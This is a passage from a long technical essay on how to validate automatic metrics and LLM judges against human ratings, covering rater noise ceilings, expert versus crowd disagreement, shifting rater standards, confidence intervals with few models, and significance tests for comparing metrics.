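| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

The ratings of clean and of badly distorted recordings were noisier relative to the differences between recordings, which explains part of the drop in correlation. But DNSMOS Pro's correlation also falls as a share of the ceiling, so the model probably is worse on these recordings. Noise doesn't fully explain the street-safety model's low correlation with the raters either, because at 0.262 it was only a little over a third of the ceiling.

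Metrics can also be noisy; an LLM judge, for example, may give a different score when run again. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this with a lower ceiling, the square root of the product of the raters' reliability and the metric's. If a judge's repeated scores correlated at 0.9, its ceiling on relevance would be √(0.713 × 0.9), or 0.80. This ceiling is unsuitable for correcting the correlation of a judge that will be run only once, because the correction removes noise that will be present in the judge's scores.

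The ceiling also differs from the performance of a single human rater, although researchers use both as upper limits. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both. Researchers measure single-rater performance by correlating each rater with the average of the others. On relevance in SummEval this gives 0.595, compared with 0.594 for the judge, so the judge was about as good as a single expert but far below the ceiling of 0.845. A metric can easily beat a single rater. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o's ratings of machine-written recipes correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, while individual raters correlated at only 0.65 with the pooled ratings. A metric should not beat the true ceiling, but its estimated correlation can come out slightly higher by chance when the sample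 is small.

### Two panels with different standards

All these calculations assume that the raters judge the right thing. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) makes it possible to test this because two panels rated the same summaries. Sixteen models each summarized 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

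The panels could differ widely on the same text. One summary, about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency, compared with 5.0 for a well-written summary of the same article. The crowdworkers gave the two summaries 2.8 and 3.4. Across the whole set, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to 0 between the panels' average scores, and they used only the expert scores in the rest of their study.

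Narayanan examined how this affects the validation of an LLM judge. The judge, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored all 1,600 summaries once, and Narayanan correlated the same scores with each panel's ratings.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
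| Experts and crowd | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A researcher with only the expert scores would call this judge fairly good, while one with only the crowd scores would call it useless. Correcting for noise does not remove this disagreement. The reliability of the crowd's average was between 0.82 and 0.83 on all four qualities, so the correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowd on relevance only from 0.073 to 0.08. On relevance, the crowd's average was more reliable than the experts' (0.713), partly because there were five crowdworkers.

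A weak judge does not explain the low correlation with the crowd's scores, since the three experts predicted those scores no better than the judge did, as the table shows. Narayanan also ran five smaller versions of the judge. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The crowdworkers were also not simply giving their overall impression for all four criteria, since the correlation between the two panels' overall scores was only 0.068.

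A test of where each panel's variance came from did expose the difference. It uses η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in scores that is left after replacing every score with its group's average. With 1,600 scores in 16 groups, chance gives about 0.009. Grouped by the model that wrote the summary, the experts' scores had an η² of 0.18 to 0.34, while the crowd's had 0.006 to 0.012, about what chance gives. Grouped by article, where chance gives 0.062, the crowd's scores had 0.11 to 0.16. The crowdworkers were responding consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, possibly its topic. Their scores contain no detectable information about which model writes better summaries, so a model-level correlation with them would be a correlation with noise. Anyone with ratings of several models can run this test without a second panel.

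It is less clear why the panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The procedure may therefore matter as much as the expertise, and Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. The ceiling of 0.845 is probably somewhat too high, because the Spearman–Brown formula assumes independent errors and experts who adjust to each other may come to share errors.

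Narayanan's study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Of the 13 resources Narayanan checked, only SummEval had the separate panels and other features that the full test requires. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* covers other judges, though on the same summaries. For seven open models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation with human ratings of summary quality was 0.688 using the three experts' ratings and 0.408 using the pooled ratings of all eight raters. Many datasets publish only a pooled score, so their users can't see this difference.

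Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models, now old, as judges on 20 datasets. On graded scores, all 11 correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts and language models may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings came from different datasets, so the tasks differed as well as the raters. SummEval provides better evidence of the effect of changing raters, because its expert and non-expert panels rated the same texts. Bavaresco and colleagues also point out that a judge and its human raters may agree because they share a bias, which the correlation between their scores cannot reveal.

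### Professional and crowd ratings of translation

Researchers in machine translation had found a similar split five years earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate translations from the 2020 WMT competition, produced by ten "systems" for each of two language pairs. Some of these systems were human translators. The professionals saw whole documents and marked every error, up to five per passage. The penalty was 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse, but only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error.

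Freitag and colleagues also asked a crowd and a separate group of professionals to rate the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. This helps separate the effect of the raters from that of the method. The table shows where three of the systems ranked (out of ten, or out of nine in WMT's own Chinese–English ranking).

| System | WMT's ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marked errors |
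|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English–German | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Human translation B, Chinese–English | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| THUNLP, a program, Chinese–English | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The professionals' rankings barely changed with the rating method, but the crowd disagreed with them even when both groups used the same scale. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and so undervalue free ones like the paraphrase. Some of the difference may be noise, because the crowd gave one rating per passage and the professionals gave three.

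Automatic metrics also agreed better with the new ratings. Averaged over the metrics in the competition, the model-level Pearson correlation for English–German rose from 0.54 with WMT's ratings to 0.88 with the professionals' error scores, and for Chinese–English it rose from 0.32 to 0.55. Almost all the metrics agreed better with the professionals than WMT's human ratings did, so faults in those ratings had made the metrics look worse than they were. But these correlations exclude the human translations. When Freitag and colleagues included them, the average Kendall correlation for English–German fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because the metrics did not give the human translations the higher scores they deserved.

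Crowd ratings once seemed good enough for evaluating translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies supporting them used older, weaker translation programs, and that the findings may not hold for better ones. Most people can spot a garbled sentence, but choosing between two fluent translations takes more skill. Human ratings that were once adequate can therefore become inadequate as models improve.

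### How the form of the rating changes the result

The questions that raters answer can matter as much as who the raters are. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 ratings of how well images from four generators, all now old, matched their prompts. Raters gave a score from 1 to 5, marked individual words of the prompt as matched or not, answered yes-or-no questions about the image, or chose between two images side by side. Half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing collections, and the researchers created the other half to test specific skills, such as counting or writing text.

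For two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the winner depended on the form:

| Form of rating | Winner on existing prompts | Winner on skill prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Imagen |
| Word by word | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Imagen |
| Yes-or-no questions | Imagen | Imagen |
| Side by side | Imagen | Imagen |

The researchers counted a win only if the difference was significant at the 0.001 level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some prompts were hard to judge, such as one asking for "a futuristic sculpture". When Wiles and colleagues kept only prompts on which raters agreed well, all four forms gave the same ranking of models on the skill prompts, though some conflicts remained on the others. However, this filter may also remove difficult prompts on which the generators really differ.

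The form also affected which metric looked best. On the existing prompts, DSG, a metric in which one model writes questions about the prompt and another answers them from the image, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.47 with raters' scores for single images. PyramidCLIP, which compares image and text directly, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.27. But PyramidCLIP predicted the raters' side-by-side choices 64% of the time, and DSG 50%. DSG's scores are coarse, so ties may account for part of this gap. Wiles and colleagues advise researchers on a tight budget to use at least one form that rates images one at a time and one that compares them.

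### Standards that rise over time

Raters can also change their standard while the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of fixed models, such as dated versions that the vendor had promised not to alter. Voters could choose one of the two answers, a tie or "both are bad".

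For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The order of the models held steady in 2024, when 92% of these votes were cast. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month (95% confidence interval for the total change over those seven months: −1.9 to 1.9 points). The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, falling by as much as 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

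Changes in who voted cannot explain the whole rise. Chen and colleagues used network addresses to follow some voters for at least a month, and found that individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The later new voters arrived, the harsher their first votes were. Allowing for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to about 1.6 points. However, the data do not include the requests, so people may have asked harder questions in ways that the labels missed. It is also unclear whether voters expected more or had become better at noticing mistakes.

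Absolute labels used for validation reflect the standard people applied when they gave them. Suppose that an LLM judge passed the same share of answers as people did in 2023, and that a year later people rejected more of the same answers. The judge would then look too lenient, although neither it nor the answers had changed. A correlation calculated within one year would hardly show this, but the mean signed error would. Pooling both years is worse if people rated the old models in 2023 and the new ones in 2024, because the new models then faced a stricter standard.

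Chen and colleagues propose to correct for the shift by keeping some fixed pairs of models in the evaluation as a reference. Suppose voters reject both answers in 20% of votes on the reference pairs in January and 28% in June. The 8-point increase measures how much stricter voters have become. If they reject both answers from a new pair of models in 25% of votes in June, the rate by January's standard is about 17%.

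They tested this on 18 fixed models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shifts from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those shifts from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction cut the average rise to 0.19 points, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Fixed models still receive new requests, so a saved set of requests and answers would be a stricter reference, and people could re-rate it when auditing a metric. The uncorrected figure is still worth reporting, because users may need more from a model than they did a year ago.

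### When a metric beats a small human evaluation

Even if human ratings are the right standard in principle, a study with too few of them can reach the wrong answer. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) treats human ratings and metrics as two ways of estimating which of two models is better. Human ratings vary a lot, but their random errors average out as more ratings are collected. A metric's average score varies little but may be biased, and scoring more outputs does not remove that bias.

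Suppose that one translation program is truly 2 points better than another on a scale from 0 to 100, and that single ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The chance that the human averages put the two programs in the wrong order is then:

| Ratings per program | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29% |
| 600 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A metric that favours the weaker program by 1 point will still rank the two programs correctly almost every time if it has scored enough outputs, but one that favours the weaker program by 3 points will almost always rank them incorrectly.

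To measure the bias in practice, Wei and Jia used WMT data from 2016 to 2019, with 261 translation systems and 1,324 system pairs. They estimated each metric's errors after removing the effects of noisy ratings and limited test sets. BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by meaning, ordered 8.6% of the pairs wrongly. A human evaluation would need about 600 ratings per system to be as accurate. Even if raters always gave each translation its exact true score, it would need about 300, because a system's translations vary in quality. The noise also limits what a validation can show, since even a perfect metric would have disagreed with the actual human ratings on about 5% of pairs.

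The advantage is greatest when two models are close in quality. Wei and Jia calculate that even such ideal raters would need to give at least 10,000 ratings to detect a 1-point difference with about 90% accuracy. In 2019 the five best Chinese–English systems were within 3 points of each other.

The argument depends on the metric's bias being small, and for summaries it was not. On the expert ratings in SummEval, the best metrics put about 29% of pairs in the wrong order after the same adjustment, far more than the human evaluation did. The figure of 600 is also an average over many pairs of translation systems from those years, so it cannot be relied on when a metric strongly favours one model.

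Wei and Jia also explicitly assume that the crowdworkers and researchers who rated the WMT translations were unbiased. Freitag and colleagues' results make this doubtful. If raters prefer literal translations, collecting more of their ratings only increases confidence in the wrong ranking of systems, and some of what Wei and Jia count as a metric's bias may be the raters' bias.

A small human evaluation can't show whether a metric's bias is small enough to trust the metric instead. That takes a large human evaluation of similar models by suitable raters. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing the ranking from their full data with a Kendall correlation of 0.9 would take 951 professional ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

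## How many models a validation needs

In a model-level correlation, each model is one data point, so a study of five models has a sample size of five, whether people rated 50 outputs from each model or 50,000. Extra ratings make each model's average human score more precise, but they don't show where a sixth model would fall. This matters because people usually validate a metric to use it on models that nobody has rated yet.

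The number of outputs still matters, because averages over too few outputs are noisy, which lowers the correlation. The outputs are the relevant sample if someone only wants to know whether a metric ranks these five models correctly, but any claim about other models has to treat the models as the sample.

### Fisher's interval

The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the true correlation is r₀, the correlation r observed with n models varies around it with a standard deviation of about (1 − r₀²)/√n. The spread is much smaller near 1 than near 0, and r can't go above 1, so "r plus or minus a fixed amount" would be wrong. Fisher used a function f(r) whose spread is nearly the same everywhere. A small change in r changes f(r) by the slope of f times that amount, so the slope has to cancel the factor 1 − r²:

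f′(r) = 1/(1 − r²), which gives f(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Statisticians write this value as z. Its standard deviation is close to 1/√(n − 3), where the 3 is a correction for small samples. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.96 standard deviations below it to 1.96 above, and converting both ends back into correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

Suppose that a metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with human scores over five models. Then z is ½ ln 19, or 1.47, and its standard deviation is 1/√2, or 0.71. The interval for z is 0.09 to 2.86, which converts back to correlations of 0.09 to 0.99. The same 0.90 means more with more models:

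| Models | 95% interval for an observed 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The lower end passes 0.80 only at 31 models. If the observed correlation is 0.95, 11 models are enough.

The standard deviation of z is different for rank correlations, and *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, by Deutsch, Dror and Roth, lists the constants. For Spearman, it is √(1 + r²/2) times as large as for Pearson, so a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with ten models has an interval of 0.53 to 0.98. For Kendall, it is √0.437/√(n − 4).

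Small studies can still separate a very good metric from a poor one. In Han and Kim's comparison of nine models, one LLM judge agreed with voters on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs, and another agreed on 21. Converting these counts to Kendall correlations and back gives rough intervals for pairwise accuracy of 84% to 98% for the first judge and 31% to 82% for the second. A comparison of nine models would not have separated two judges that got 34 and 31 pairs right.

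The calculation assumes that the models are drawn independently from the population of models the metric will be used on. In practice, researchers use whatever models are available, and many of these are versions of one another. If 20 models come from five developers and the metric misjudges each developer's models in the same way, the evidence is closer to five cases than to 20. The calculation also assumes that the metric scores and the human scores are normally distributed. Deutsch and colleagues found that they generally aren't in summarisation, and a single very weak model is enough to violate the assumption.

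### Four models

A correlation across four models is, on its own, almost no evidence that a metric tracks quality. If a metric's scores were random draws from a normal distribution, unrelated to quality, every Pearson correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely. The metric would therefore reach 0.90 or more in 5% of studies and 0.50 or more in 25%.

Subtracting the average from four models' scores leaves three free numbers, because the results must sum to zero. The metric's scores and the human scores therefore each give a direction in three-dimensional space, and their Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between those directions. If the metric's direction is random, this cosine is the height of a random point on a sphere of radius 1, measured along the human scores' direction. Slices of a sphere that are equally thick have equal surface areas, so every correlation from −1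 to 1 is equally likely.

Comparing ranks is no better. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a metric that ranks them at random has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human order. A two-sided test also counts the exact reverse, so the p-value for a perfect match is 2/24, or 0.083, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. With five models, the p-value for a perfect match is 2/120, or 0.017.

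*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025), a large study by researchers at Meta and Stanford, had this problem. It examined whether scores on standard benchmarks predict what people think of a chatbot. The researchers tested four Llama 2 chat models, now old, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,100 paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three annotators for each comparison. The researchers averaged these ratings into 55 human evaluations by topic and correlated each with 160 benchmark scores.

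They reported that most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations. Three human evaluations, all about safety or adversarial requests, correlated negatively with most benchmarks, and two (language assistance and open question answering) showed no correlation. Each of these 8,800 correlations is calculated from four data points. By Fisher's formula, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to 1.00, and a correlation of 0 has one of −0.96 to 0.96. The true correlations for the two evaluations that showed none could therefore have almost any value.

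Chance alone would not produce mostly strong positive correlations, since a random metric is as likely to correlate negatively as positively. Model size is a likelier explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Llama 2 partly because its models differ in scale "with minimal variations" otherwise. This is a good design for studying scale, but it leaves size as the main difference between the models. Larger models of one family tend to do better at nearly everything, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate across the four models, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The number of parameters would itself look like an excellent metric. Users need to know whether a benchmark still predicts people's opinions when two models of similar size come from different developers, and a single family contains no such pair.

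Schaeffer and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to break the table of correlations down into independent patterns. Four models allow at most three such patterns, for the same geometric reason as above, and random scores would also have given three. So finding only three patterns doesn't indicate several underlying factors in performance, though they interpreted it that way.

Finally, they fitted a linear model to three of the four chatbots and used about 150 benchmark scores to predict how people would rate the fourth. Most predictions were close. But the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models fall between the other two in size, so size alone might have predicted their ratings well too. The researchers warn against over-interpreting the predictions because the sample is small and the method assumes linearity. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they call automatic metrics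 "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

### BLEU's five systems

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five sets of translations, three by programs and two by people. BLEU's correlations with human judgement were 0.99 and 0.96, with 95% Fisher intervals of 0.85 to 1.00 and 0.51 to 1.00.

The IBM team measured sampling error across sentences but not across systems. To check whether another 500 sentences would give the same result, they divided their test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and calculated BLEU on each block. All four differences between systems next to each other in the ranking were significant, with t-statistics from 3.4 to 24 against a threshold of 1.7. This is good evidence that BLEU would rank the same five systems in the same order on similar text, but it isn't evidence about how BLEU would rank a sixth system.

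BLEU ranked all five systems, three programs and two human translators, in the same order as human judges did. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. But the largest gap in BLEU scores was between the best program (0.09) and the weaker human translator (0.19), and a metric that separated people from programs but ordered each group at random would have a 1 in 12 chance of getting all five right. The validation made it very likely that BLEU measured something about quality, but didn't show how well it would distinguish two good programs. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* later described two significant counterexamples to BLEU's correlation with human judgement, and argued that a better translation program doesn't necessarily have a higher BLEU score.

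### A metric whose verdict changed

Research on grammar correction shows that conclusions drawn from about a dozen systems can be unstable. The CoNLL-2014 competition produced corrections of student essays by 12 programs, and researchers usually added the uncorrected text as a thirteenth "system". In 2015, two teams independently had people rank these outputs, and most later arguments about metrics for this task relied on their rankings.

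I-measure, one of the metrics, estimates how much better or worse a correction is than the original text. *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2015) collected 28,146 pairwise judgements from three people and found practically no correlation between I-measure and the human ranking. *There's No Comparison* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2016) used the other team's ranking and also found no correlation when calculating I-measure once over all the text, but a strong one when scoring each sentence and averaging the results. *Enabling Robust Grammatical Error Correction in New Domains* (Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault, 2019) collected new ratings for three kinds of text and found that I-measure was the most consistent of the standard metrics.

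| Year | Outputs rated | How I-measure was calculated | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The 2014 programs and the original text | All text at once | −0.05 |
| 2016 | The 2014 programs | All text at once | 0.06 |
| 2016 | The 2014 programs | Sentence by sentence | 0.75 |
| 2019 | Six newer programs and three baselines | Not the same data | 0.82 to 0.92 |

In their survey *Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023) cite this history as the best demonstration that human judgements are subjective, and they call for caution. Subjectivity is only part of the explanation. Both 2016 figures use the same human ranking, so the jump from 0.06 to 0.75 came entirely from the change in averaging method. The 2019 study changed the programs, the texts and the rating method, so its result can't confirm or refute the earlier ones.

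The raters do explain some of the other reversals. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*, calculated several metrics' Spearman correlations with both of the 2015 rankings:

| Metric | Larger set of rankings | Smaller set of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| M² | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| iBLEU | 0.23 | −0.46 |

BLEU came second of eight metrics when compared with one human ranking and sixth when compared with the other, although both rankings covered the same programs. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) notes that the team that collected the larger set had reported a negative correlation for BLEU, so results based on the same human ranking disagreed on whether the correlation was positive or negative. Choshen and Abend blame low agreement between raters. They also point out that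 people ranked only some of the sentences, while researchers ran the metrics on the whole test set.

All such disturbances are worse when there are few systems. Suppose a metric ranks 13 systems perfectly, and new ratings then move the best system to last place and leave the others in order. Spearman's correlation falls from 1 to 0.57. With 50 systems, the same move would lower it only to 0.88.

Napoles and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that 12 outputs were too few to separate the metrics, except for I-measure calculated on all the text at once. GLEU, the best of the metrics that use reference corrections, had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 (95% Fisher interval 0.51 to 0.95), and M², the weakest, had 0.64 (0.11 to 0.89). Researchers still cited such differences for years as grounds for preferring GLEU. In a later study of programs that correct Czech, GLEU, M² and I-measure all had correlations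 with human rankings between 0.95 and 0.98.

### Resampling models, inputs or both

Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval without assuming normally distributed scores. The computer draws a new dataset from the old one at random, with replacement, so some items occur more than once and others not at all. It calculates the correlation in the new dataset, then repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The confidence interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

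A metric's scores form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each input, and Deutsch and colleagues point out three ways to resample it.

- Drawing only inputs gives an interval for the same models on new inputs.
- Drawing only models gives an interval for new models on the same inputs.
- Drawing both gives an interval for new models on new inputs, which is the usual situation of someone who uses a metric.

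They compared the methods on three sets of rated summaries, from 58, 16 and 25 summarisation systems. They split the systems and the inputs in half at random, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times for each method. The table shows how often the interval contained the model-level correlation of QAEval, a metric that checks whether a summary answers questions about the text.

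| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Drawing systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Drawing both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Sampling only the inputs did worst on all three datasets, so the choice of models contributes more uncertainty than the choice of inputs. Many published error bars for metrics account only for variation in the inputs and are therefore too narrow for claims about new models.

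Deutsch and colleagues wanted the intervals to contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time, and concluded that drawing both is best. Their target is arguably too strict, because the other half's correlation has its own sampling error. When the two halves are equally large, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation should contain the other half's value only about 83% of the time. By that standard, Fisher's formula does reasonably well despite its doubtful assumptions, and drawing both gives intervals somewhat wider than necessary for the two smaller datasets. Drawing only inputs gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard.

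The resulting intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, a common metric that counts shared word pairs, the interval for the Kendall correlation with human scores ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on the dataset with 58 systems. On SummEval's expert ratings, which cover 16 systems, it ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might order anything from fewer than a tenth to more than half of the pairs of systems wrongly. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true value is at either extreme, but conclude that researchers should rely less on such metrics. Both datasets were among the largest available at the time.

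Bootstrapping cannot make up for having too few models. With four models, each bootstrap sample consists of four draws with replacement, and about a third of these samples contain only two different models. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation in those samples is 1 or −1, regardless of how good the metric is.

### Testing whether one metric beats another

Two metrics can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly, because researchers compare both with the same human scores on the same models. If a model is unusual, it may lower both correlations together and leave the difference between them intact. The Williams test, long the standard in machine translation, allows for this. It uses three Pearson correlations: a between the first metric and people, b between the second metric and people, and c between the two metrics. The test statistic is

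t = (a − b) √[(n − 1)(1 + c)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4]

where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc, and t has n − 3 degrees of freedom. Some invented examples show how it behaves when one metric leads the other by 0.10:

| Correlations with people | Correlation between metrics | Models | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.09 |
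| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.23 |

A difference between two metrics is easier to detect when they resemble each other, because they then share most of their errors, and much harder to detect when both are mediocre. Deutsch and colleagues saw the effect of mediocre metrics in real data from the 2019 WMT competition for German–English translation. The metrics' correlations with human judgement averaged 0.9, and the Williams test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs. After the researchers shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found three. Correlations of about 0.6 are common for summaries, so a non-significant Williams test on summary metrics is weak evidence that they are equally good.

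Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The test puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores for each summary with a probability of one half, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a larger difference than the observed one. The test can also swap scores for whole systems or whole inputs, just as the bootstrap can resample them.

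Comparing the tests required a pair of metrics of which one was almost certainly worse. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and the worse metric was a version of it that used only a random part of each summary. At the system level, the Williams test and the bootstrap almost never detected the difference, while the permutation test that swapped individual summaries often did.

One way to test whether one metric agrees with human judgement better than another is to swap their scores at random, one summary at a time, and see how often the shuffled metrics differ as much as the originals. It is doubtful that the test's conclusions hold for new systems as well as new inputs, although its proponents expect them to. For every system, each shuffled metric gets about half its scores from each original. With many inputs, the two shuffled metrics are therefore nearly identical, so almost any real difference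 between the originals looks significant, even if only four systems were tested. A significant result is good evidence that one metric did better on these systems, but how strongly it suggests that the metric will do better on others still depends on how many systems there were.

### BenchBench

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined the same problem in benchmark comparisons in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. Developers often justify a new benchmark by showing that it ranks language models much as an established one does. The researchers gathered results from more than 50 benchmarks up to January 2024, all for models that are now old, and recalculated the agreement between benchmarks with different sets of models.

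With few models, the Kendall correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a set of questions on which a language model grades the answers, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. A developer could honestly report either figure. Because Chatbot Arena consists of human votes, this comparison also tests an LLM judge against human judgement. Most of the other comparisons involve no human raters, and two automatic benchmarks may agree because they share a fault.

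Correlations between benchmarks were also lower for models with consecutive leaderboard ranks, such as 3rd to 7th, than for the same number of models picked at random. The difference was largest for small sets of models. Two benchmarks could agree well over the whole range but poorly on the best models, and different benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

Perlitz and colleagues give four pieces of advice, which they have built into a software package called BenchBench:

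1. Use at least ten models, preferably more, and pick them at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods.
2. Report agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, so that readers can find the figure that suits their decision.
3. Compare the new benchmark with the average of several established ones, because the choice of a single reference also changes the result. AlpacaEval 2, for example, agreed well with Chatbot Arena and only moderately with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities.
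4. Judge agreement relative to what other benchmarks achieve, and not by a fixed threshold.

Each of the first three reduces variation or makes it visible, and the same reasoning applies to metrics and human raters. Ten models is a sensible minimum but still gives an imprecise estimate, since an observed Pearson correlation of 0.90 is consistent with a true correlation of 0.62. Randomly chosen models are also not independent if most of the available ones descend from a few families. One benchmark that Perlitz and colleagues mention had been validated on six models in only three sizes, which is closer to the Llama 2 study than to a random sample.

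### Whether a fixed cut-off makes sense

Researchers often call agreement "high" if a correlation exceeds some round number, but Perlitz and colleagues found no consistent standard for this threshold. Some studies applied the same one to rank and Pearson correlations, although Pearson was consistently higher than Kendall, a rank correlation, on the same benchmarks. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore easier to pass with Pearson than with Kendall.

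A threshold also ignores the number of models. Suppose that a journal accepts any metric with an observed Pearson correlation of at least 0.80. By Fisher's approximation, mistakes would be about this common:

| Models | A metric with a true correlation of 0.60 passes | A metric with a true correlation of 0.90 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 30% |
| 10 | 14% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

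Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.80 would solve this part of the problem. The observed correlation would then have to be about 0.99 with 5 models, 0.95 with 10, 0.92 with 20 and 0.88 with 50. Good metrics would fail more often in small studies, which is reasonable if accepting a bad metric does more harm than delaying a good one.

The relative threshold in BenchBench is based on how well many existing benchmarks agree with the same reference. It expresses the new benchmark's agreement as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the existing benchmarks' average. If they average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a new benchmark at 0.75 has a Z-score of 0.5. This allows for a difficult set of models, on which every benchmark agrees less with the reference. Applied to metrics, the same method would show whether a new one is better than existing ones,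 which helps when choosing between them. But it can't show that any of them is good enough, because an average metric would get a Z-score of 0 even if all of them were poor.

A cut-off is easier to defend if it follows from a decision. A developer who can tolerate one wrongly ordered pair of models in ten needs a pairwise accuracy of 90%, or a Kendall correlation of 0.80. If the metric orders 95% of pairs correctly in the validation, the lower end of the interval exceeds that threshold at roughly 17 models. The developer should set the tolerance before seeing the results, and should measure accuracy on models about as close in quality as those the metric will have to separate. The tolerance also has to allow for noise in the human ratings. With only six or seven rated models, only a nearly perfect correlation would pass, so the developer needs other kinds of evidence until people have rated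 more models.

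## How the choice of models changes the correlation

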